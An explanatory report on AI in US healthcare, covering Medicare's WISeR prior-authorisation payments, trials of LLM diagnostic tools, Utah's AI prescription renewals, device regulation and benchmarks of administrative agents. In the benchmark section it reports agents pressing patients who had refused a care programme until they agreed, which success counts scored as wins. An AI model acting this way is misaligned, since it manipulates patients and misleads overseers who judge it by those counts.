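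### What one refusal pays

The payment for refusing a request is the benchmark, less a discount, multiplied by the payment rate and the quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for visits that included the service, excluding the patient's share and adjusted to current rates. If a rule change makes past prices misleading, as the new rate for skin substitutes might, CMS can use only the claims made since the change. The discount removes savings that the regional contractors were already making, and equals the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. The payment rate is 25 per cent for every service and state. The quality multiplier depends on the vendor's score for accuracy, timeliness and other measures. Scores of 85 or more earn the full amount, scores from 60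 to 84 earn 95 per cent, and lower scores earn 90 per cent.

For the stimulator, the table uses KFF's 2024 national average of $17,200 as the benchmark, with an assumed 10 per cent discount. The actual figures for Ohio will differ.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | – | $17,200 |
| Less the discount | $17,200 × 0.90 | $15,480 |
| Payment rate | $15,480 × 0.25 | $3,870 |
| Quality score of 85 or more | $3,870 × 1.00 | $3,870 |
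| Quality score of 60 to 84 | $3,870 × 0.95 | $3,677 |
| Quality score below 60 | $3,870 × 0.90 | $3,483 |

The vendor earns nothing for approving the request. It loses its payment for a refusal if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if the practice gives the treatment and wins an appeal. When a vendor refuses a claim on the second route, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on that claim instead of the benchmark.

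### Whether the safeguards remove the incentive to refuse

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this design discourages wrongful refusals. CMS requires a clinician's review, audits decisions, pays a vendor only once per patient and service, and makes the vendor bear the cost of any resubmissions. Vendors with a high rate of inaccurate decisions may also have to leave the model, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

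EFF objects that a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, and the guide's figures confirm this. A vendor with the lowest score would need 1,112 paid refusals of the stimulator to earn as much as one with the highest score earns from 1,000. A vendor could therefore earn more by refusing carelessly if this raised its paid refusals by 12 per cent, even if its score fell from the highest to the lowest.

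Losing payments after successful resubmissions is a bigger deterrent, but its strength depends on the price of the service. Suppose a vendor refuses 100 requests it should have approved, and practices get 90 of them approved by resubmitting once. At $50 a review, PHTI's upper estimate for an insurer, the resubmissions cost the vendor $4,500. If the requests were for a stimulator, the other ten refusals would earn $38,700, leaving the vendor $34,200 better off than if it had approved everything. With a benchmark of $300, the ten refusals would earn only $675, and the vendor would lose $3,825. The incentive to refuse wrongly is therefore strongest for expensive implants and may disappear for cheap treatments.

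Perhaps few providers will resubmit denied requests. In Medicare Advantage, they appeal only 12 per cent of denials, although resubmitting to a WISeR vendor may be easier than a formal appeal. The guide also lets vendors refuse requests for technical errors or insufficient documents, and its payment conditions do not clearly rule out paying for such refusals. A vendor might therefore be paid for a refusal because the practice never sends a missing document. However, CMS's payment summary limits payment to requests that fail Medicare's coverage criteria, so the agency may intend to exclude these cases. Because a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, the guide also appears to allow a second payment for the same patient.

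CMS can also withhold payments or end a vendor's contract, and a vendor hoping for six years of business has reason to avoid both. How much this deters wrongful refusals depends on how many decisions CMS audits and how it judges them. Although the safeguards reduce the incentive to refuse, the formula still pays vendors for refusals but not for approvals.

### What the records show

EFF sued for records of the model in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. It added more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). The first batch shows that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. One status report lists a request unanswered for 83 days, although vendors are supposed to answer within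 72 hours.

The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

| Vendor and state | What CMS complained about | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed a late, rushed start and said the faults did not affect clinical review |
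| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. It later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), by the law firm Parker Poe, points out that the finding against Virtix concerned speed, not the accuracy of its AI.

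Providers' accounts match the letters. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. The survey is small, covers only Virtix's state, and comes from hospitals that want less paperwork. In Ohio, one respondent to a feedback form described patients phoning in tears while they waited. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also quotes people who call the trial "horrendous".

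This evidence does not show how many refusals were wrong. In the six states, 207,500 people had one of the services in 2024, or about 52,000 a quarter, so 20,000 refusals by two vendors is a lot. But the vendors may have counted resubmissions, and some patients have several treatments a year. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, and early requests may have lacked documents that practices did not yet know they had to send. Independent clinicians could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of requests without knowing which had been refused.

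The records contain even less information about AI. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias and hallucinations, but little is known about how these systems work. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Neither AI nor a clinician would have judged any requests approved that way. A high refusal rate elsewhere could come from the software, the clinicians who signed the refusals, or the vendor's instructions to them.

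### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

The first independent study of the model's effects appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues used EHR data to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* (2026) gives the results.

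| Service | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | about −21% | about −9% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −21% | −18% | about −20% |

Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall, rather than something else happening in those states.

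Refusals do not account for all of the fall. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment because the paperwork was not worth it, and some patients may have had their injections later. Delays would help explain why the effect on injections shrank so quickly, though doctors may instead have learned what the vendors wanted. Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

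The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the comparison states generally did not require approval for these services. It measures the effect of prior authorisation by paid vendors, whatever tools they used. To test the AI, CMS could have assigned some states to vendors that worked under the same rules and payments but did not use AI.

If use stayed 15 to 20 per cent lower, the roughly $400 million spent on services other than skin substitutes in the six states would fall by $60 million to $80 million a year, not counting what Medicare pays the vendors. The new rate for skin substitutes would save about $9 billion a year nationwide if CMS's forecast holds and spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level.

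### Congress and the model's future

In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching the model "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the vendors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution by Ron Wyden, a Democrat, to repeal the model. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that senators voted along party lines.

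Opposition in the House has been less partisan. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on the model, but the final budget law left the ban out. In June 2026 the committee approved another ban, which would also cover similar programmes in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that kept the model running.

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. A planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. Some of these would need urgent decisions, so delays like those in the first months would be more dangerous.

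The temporary funding law expires on 11 December 2026. Hanson reported in November that the next spending bill could give opponents a chance to stop the model before Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

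## Language models as diagnostic support

Before anyone wrote a note about the woman with back pain or asked her insurer to approve a scan, a doctor had to judge what was probably wrong with her. LLMs are now also used to support that judgement. The products differ in what information the software receives and who makes the final decision.

| Form | What the software sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
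| Chat assistant or literature tool | The clinician's question, sometimes with the record | The clinician, who chose to ask |
| Background check in the EHR | Whatever the clinician has entered so far | The clinician, who may have to acknowledge an alert first |
| Suggestions inside a scribe | The transcript, sometimes with the record | The clinician, who reviews the draft |
| Interview before the visit | The patient's typed answers | The clinician, at the visit |
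| Automated prescription renewal | The existing prescription and the patient's answers | The software, within set limits |

A chat assistant such as OpenEvidence answers only the question it gets, so it is little help to a doctor who hasn't thought to ask about a trapped nerve. A background check runs on every visit and can raise a possibility the doctor missed, but only by interrupting people. Both depend on what somebody has typed. If the note records a husband's numb foot as the patient's own symptom, a background check may warn of a trapped nerve in a patient who has no numbness.

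### Written cases

Most early tests gave the model a complete written case and asked for the diagnosis. This assumes that somebody has already asked the right questions and ordered the right tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers instead had the doctor or model request each piece of information from a separate LLM that holds the full case. They also added up the estimated cost of the tests ordered.

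Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses LLMs to play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each test against its price. In 2025 its researchers reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, and that the panel raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points.

An updated version of the study appeared in Science in October 2026. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026) gives results for 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use textbooks and web searches and 22 per cent for those who could not. On cases from an emergency department database, it scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5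 did best, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026). Much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the panel added to it.

The strongest recent models are therefore well ahead of generalist physicians on written cases. But hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. The journal cases are also all difficult, so they cannot show how often the system would order needless tests for people with ordinary complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

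A model's score is also a poor guide to how well a doctor will do with its help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own, with a prompt from the researchers, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

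GPT-4 helped more with decisions about tests and treatment. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, found that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. Both trials tested a model that is now several generations old, but a newer trial had a similar result to the first. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time in a clinical trial without making their diagnoses more accurate.

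### Patients in Boston

Real records are messier than written cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model as o1-preview, released in 2024. Its answers could not affect anyone's care, and it worked from what hospital staff had already chosen to examine and write down.

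Google's AMIE gathers information from patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic typed answers to the chatbot's questions up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses the missing information to choose its next question. At the end, it told the patient which diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

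A physician watched each conversation by video and could stop it for safety reasons. No physician had to do so, but they corrected AMIE or added something three times. Once, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six corrections or additions.

For the 98 patients who attended their visit, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included it in 90 per cent of cases. It was in the top three in 75 per cent and first in 56 per cent. Physicians who rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without knowing their source saw no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value.

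The final diagnosis is a weak standard here. No test had confirmed it for 52 of the 98 patients, and the treating clinicians had been sent AMIE's list before they decided, so some of the agreement may come from clinicians adopting AMIE's suggestions. The clinic excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group. The Lancet published it in October 2026, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

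### Background checks in Nairobi

The best evidence on whether an LLM improves care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a field such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines. The model returns green for no concern, yellow to light up a bell that the officer can ignore, or red to open a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

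Researchers have tested nearly identical versions of the tool in two studies. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines a roll-out to a randomly chosen half of the officers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial.

| | Roll-out study | Randomised trial |
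|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 officers | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 officers |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in a sample of records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed with the tool, 2.0% without (no significant difference) |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, champions among colleagues, personal scores | None beyond routine practice |

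The roll-out study's figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it. But reviewers often disagreed about whether the same record contained an error. They also saw only the records, so an officer whom the tool prompted to write more would look more careful even if the patient got the same treatment. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those seen with the tool and 4.3 per cent of the others were no better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

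The trial found the same improvement in records. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis, did not clearly change. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Failure was more common with the tool before adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23 per cent of the patients in the tool group and 9 per cent of the others.

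Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They calculate that detecting modest differences in events as rare as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients. The results do not support claims of a large benefit, but a tool that costs 4 cents per patient may be worth having for a small one, and patients in this trial spent 15 cents less on antibiotics with it.

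### Missing information

A model can reason well about a case and still fail because it lacks an important detail. For example, a patient may not mention that the pain wakes them at night unless someone asks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation in which LLMs did better at the final diagnosis than at treatment or the initial list of possible diagnoses. Doctors in a clinic usually start with that list. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested models as the evidence about a patient changed and found that they handled new information poorly.

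Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which members of the public were no better at working out what their symptoms meant with a chatbot than without one. The article attributes this to the conversations between people and chatbots, since the models had the medical knowledge.

Developers can reply that software can learn to ask questions, as MAI-DxO and AMIE do. AMIE's results in Boston are encouraging on that point, but it could not examine patients, and two had to leave the study because the problem they wanted to discuss was not the one on their chart. Software that reads only the doctor's note in the background will miss such a problem, though a text interview can bring it out.

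### Good alerts, ignored

In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573 and disregarded it in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, which must include many of the partial responses.

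Penda had already tried alert designs that failed. One ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had explained the plan and did not want to take it back. In another, acknowledging one alert triggered the next, which produced a chain of pop-ups. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice would not be useful. Responses were slow at first, but its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

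Encouragement also helped. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first it was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups of officers, though those without the tool never saw their alerts. After Penda sent officers their own rates and colleagues coached them, the share fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it. The later trial did not include this encouragement, which may be one reason it found a smaller benefit.

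Pressing clinicians to obey every alert has its own risks. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of visits that ended on red for diagnosis, and none in the rest. They also found diagnostic errors in 21 per cent of visits that ended on green, which an officer who took green as approval would have missed.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a tool that combines several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The tool fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less during the pilot.

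### Wrong advice, followed

Automation bias also affects diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with and without an LLM's help. The researchers did not tell them that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians were more accurate overall with the model's help, but they also followed some of its wrong advice.

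A model's advice can improve a doctor's average accuracy and still harm some patients. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly and a model would diagnose 86 correctly. A doctor who always accepts the model's answer will also get 86 right. But if the doctor alone would have solved 8 of the 14 cases that the model gets wrong, the advice leaves those 8 patients worse off. A hospital that looks only at the average will see a clear improvement, even though the harmed patients and their lawyers will look at the individual cases.

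Doctors may never read the source shown for each recommendation, just as they may never read the transcript a scribe links to. The source may also fail to support the advice, as some citations in the skin study did. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, as an insurer could ask its reviewers to do, adds a step to every visit, and a doctor can still change a correct answer afterwards.

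In Kenya, the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. No serious adverse event in the trial was linked to the tool, but only 33 occurred in total, too few to rule out a rare harm.

### Skills that fade

Doctors who rely on a model for years may get worse at working without it. Evidence for this with LLMs is scarce, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* mentions the risk only as a question for future research. The closest evidence comes from image software that points out polyps during a colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. Doctors working without the software found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in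 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

Korom and colleagues offer evidence for the opposite effect. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the tool, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among those without it. Officers with the tool were avoiding mistakes before the software flagged them. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that the software doesn't flag. Researchers could test these explanations by switching the tool off after several months and comparing the officers with colleagues who never had it.

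New doctors face a different problem, since they would have no earlier skill to lose. A doctor who has always had a list of possible diagnoses on the screen may never learn to write such a list without help. Teaching hospitals could withhold the tool until a trainee has written a first assessment, though they would have to accept more errors from trainees in the meantime.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

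In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. The AI can renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. If the AI approves a renewal, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4.

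A physician checks the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the software can act alone, and reviewers then sample about 10 per cent of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if physicians found no serious error in the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, so the later sampling matters more for finding uncommon errors.

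Renewing a drug is simpler than choosing one, but somebody still has to judge whether it remains right for the patient. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objects that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Reviewing the paperwork would not supply the missing reading. The American Medical Association has urged caution and wants clinicians to remain central to prescribing, according to Medical Economics (2026). *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a review, argues that LLMs are not yet safe for any autonomous decision support.

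The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* justifies the pilot on the grounds that prescription renewals take up clinicians' time and that patients who cannot get one promptly may go without their medicine. The pilot should therefore be compared with what happens when patients run out of tablets, as well as with careful doctors. Utah has also signed an agreement with a second company, Legion Health. These agreements relax state rules on who may practise medicine, but a state cannot change the federal rules on medical devices.

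### When advice makes software a medical device

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions, which the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
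- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software qualified only if it gave a list of options. Critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even when guidelines recommended only one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined this term. Such software is still legally a device,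 so the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

Software that listed muscle strain, a slipped disc and a trapped nerve for the woman's doctor, with reasons for each, could qualify for the exemption. Software that read her MRI scan could not. A chatbot that gave her the list directly could not qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The hardest condition for an LLM to meet is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for its advice. An LLM can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and it is debatable whether a doctor can properly review the basis from such an explanation.

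The guidance also covers documentation tools. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA may choose not to regulate this software if a clinician checks the result, the software does not analyse the image itself, and it draws on well-established medical sources.

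Great Britain and the European Union have no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Both start from the manufacturer's stated purpose, and software meant to help diagnose or treat an individual patient is generally a medical device. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. After Brexit, Great Britain kept rules based on older EU law, under which much decision-support software has historically fallen into class I, where companies certify their own products.

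A small change in what a scribe writes can make it a medical device. In Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises the visit is not a device, as Fox and colleagues explain. The note "MRI of lumbar spine if insurer approves" is a summary if the doctor said it, but advice if the doctor did not and the company built the scribe to propose suitable tests. The EU's rules do not mention scribes, so whether one is a device there also depends on the purpose the company states. In both places, a hospital that switches on diagnostic suggestions in a scribe it already owns needs to check whether the company has certified that feature, because the approval or exemption the hospital relied on may cover only the summaries.

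## How much of the work could be automated

Estimates of how much software could save on American medical paperwork range from about $19 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The researchers counted different things, and none counted hours actually saved. Converting their figures into hours takes several more steps, each of which reduces the total.

### Tasks, messages and dollars

The best-known scores for task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. Human reviewers and GPT-4 used a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. About 15 per cent of US workers' tasks met this standard with a model alone, and about half did when the reviewers also counted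 software built on top of a model, such as an AI scribe. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports the main result of *GPTs are GPTs*, that about 80 per cent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could see at least half affected.

The reviewers had GPT-3.5 in mind, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the scores leave out how often people will use a tool, and they don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. They are also based on tasks rather than hours, so a form that a clinic fills in once a year can count as much as the notes its doctors write all day. Exposure tends to be higher in better-paid occupations, but that average doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors or its billing clerks have more to gain.

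CAQH's 2025 Index counts 68.8 billion medical exchanges between providers and insurers, which cost the two sides $75.3 billion. CAQH calculates that they could save another $18.7 billion a year by making the remaining manual exchanges fully electronic. This would require both sides to adopt a shared message format, but no language model. Of the medical plans CAQH surveyed, 63 per cent were still building the interface for prior authorisation that federal rules require by January 2027, and only 20 per cent of providers had begun. A practice can avoid the wait by using an AI agent that types into an insurer's web portal. Some of the money that agents could save would therefore be saved by a shared format anyway.

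The largest estimates start from national spending. PHTI puts administrative waste at $350 billion a year, based on a 2019 review by William Shrank and colleagues. That total includes up to $84 billion of fraud and abuse, which is not paperwork. The other $266 billion is administrative complexity. The review found no studies of measures that would reduce it, and nobody knows how much of it software could remove. In 2023 Nikhil Sahni and colleagues added up the savings from possible uses of AI at hospitals, physician groups and insurers, and estimated a total of $200 billion to $360 billion a year, or 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending. Their estimate covers clinical as well as administrative uses and assumes that organisations adopt the tools widely within five years.

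### From exposure to hours in a clinician's week

For a task exposed to automation, the hours saved equal the time the task takes, multiplied by the share of cases in which people use the tool and the share of time it saves in those cases, minus the time they spend checking its work.

In the study of five academic health systems, AI scribes saved clinicians 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. That was about a tenth of the time they spent on notes, so notes took about 160 minutes per eight hours of appointments. GAO cites a saving of two minutes per appointment, or 20 per cent, which implies ten minutes per note. Physicians in the UCLA trial used their scribes in about 30 per cent of visits.

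| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on notes in a week | 160 minutes × 3 | 8 hours |
| Notes in a week | 480 minutes ÷ 10 | 48 |
| Notes that start from a scribe's draft | 48 × 30% | about 14 |
| Time saved | 14.4 × 2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Time saved if each draft needs one more minute of checking | 14.4 × 1 minute | 14 minutes |

The measured saving of 16 minutes per eight hours comes to 48 minutes a week for this clinician. This is somewhat more than the calculation gives, perhaps because the clinicians in that study used their scribes more often. By either figure, the saving is about 1 per cent of the 57-hour week that GAO reports for US clinicians.

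Writing notes is an obvious candidate for the label "exposed" in an exposure score, which would mean that a model could at least halve the time it takes. That would save at least four hours a week, five times the measured saving. In the American Medical Association's survey, physicians spend about 20 hours a week on indirect care and administration combined. If all of that work were exposed, the saving would be at least ten hours.

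Low use explains part of the gap, but even if the clinician used the scribe at every visit, a 20 per cent saving on eight hours would be only 96 minutes. The rest of the gap comes from the condition that quality must not fall. A scribe drafts a note within about a minute, but the doctor still has to check and complete it. One more minute of checking per draft would halve the saving.

### Whole tasks in a simulated office

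Exposure scores are based on people's judgement of what a model could do. Tests measure its actual performance, but their results depend heavily on how much of the job they cover.

MedHELM, a set of tests from Stanford, scores models' written answers to text prompts. Models available in early 2025 scored between 0.73 and 0.85 out of 1 on writing clinical notes, and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, scored 73.4 per cent on HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 conversations written by physicians and includes documentation tasks. The score falls to 59.8 per cent after a penalty for long answers.

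Office work also involves finding the right screen, moving files and knowing when to stop. Bedi and colleagues watched hospital staff for more than 100 hours before designing HealthAdminBench. In this benchmark, agents had to finish whole tasks using a simulated record system, insurer portals and fax line. The table groups results from HealthAdminBench and Chen and colleagues' χ-Bench by whose work the agents were doing. Each row shows the best agent for that kind of task.

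| Whose work | Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who request authorisations | HealthAdminBench | 38.3% |
| Staff who request authorisations | χ-Bench | 29.3% |
| Billing staff who handle denials and appeals | HealthAdminBench | 25.0% |
| Staff who order equipment such as walkers | HealthAdminBench | 73.3% |
| Nurses and physicians who review requests for an insurer | χ-Bench | 41.3% |
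| Nurses who coordinate long-term care | χ-Bench | 32.0% |

Equipment orders were easiest because they mostly consist of downloading set documents, faxing them and recording that this was done. There were only 15 such orders, though. Appeals need more judgement about why the insurer refused. Coders are missing from the table because neither test covered coding.

Agents often failed at things that office workers find trivial. They forgot details from earlier screens, rarely went back when a form asked for something they had not collected, and avoided downloading and uploading files. When documents were missing, some tried to submit or fax incomplete paperwork, according to Stanford Medicine's *The $1 trillion problem AI still can't yet solve* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Stanford develops real world benchmarks for healthcare AI agents* reports that many models also struggled with complex workflows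 and with moving between systems in MedAgentBench, a test of everyday clinical tasks.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents a full queue, as a clerk would have. With 25 authorisation tasks in one session, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 29.3 to 8.0 per cent, and on the insurer's reviews it fell from 32.0 to 2.7 per cent. In the sessions the researchers inspected, agents typically had about 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. A hospital could avoid this by starting a new session for each case. A more worrying problem appeared in 337 failed attempts at care coordination, where the agent kept describing a programme to a patient who had refused it until the patient agreed. A count of completed enrolments would include those as successes.

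These scores could overstate or understate how well the agents would do in real offices. Bedi and colleagues left out security codes, session timeouts and changes to the portals, all of which interrupt real work, but the agents also had no training for these systems. When the researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks, it completed 40 per cent of the other 35, up from 17 per cent before training. It beat the best commercial model in the same set-up by 14 points, a lead of only about five tasks.

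The scores also go out of date quickly. By June 2026 newer models had reached 51.9 per cent on Anthropic's own version of HealthAdminBench. On AutomationBench, a test of general office workflows with no medical content, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for the model it replaced only months earlier. A hospital that ruled out agents because of a test from the spring should test them again.

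### An authorisation clerk's week

An agent that completes half its tasks saves less than half the time, because someone has to check which tasks it completed. The average time saved per request is the success rate multiplied by the time a request takes by hand, minus the time it takes to check an attempt.

The AMA's figures of 39 requests and 13 hours per physician per week work out to 20 minutes a request. Suppose checking an agent's attempt takes five minutes and staff redo each failed request from the start.

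| Success rate | Minutes saved per request | Hours saved per week, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 38.3% (best result on authorisations in HealthAdminBench) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
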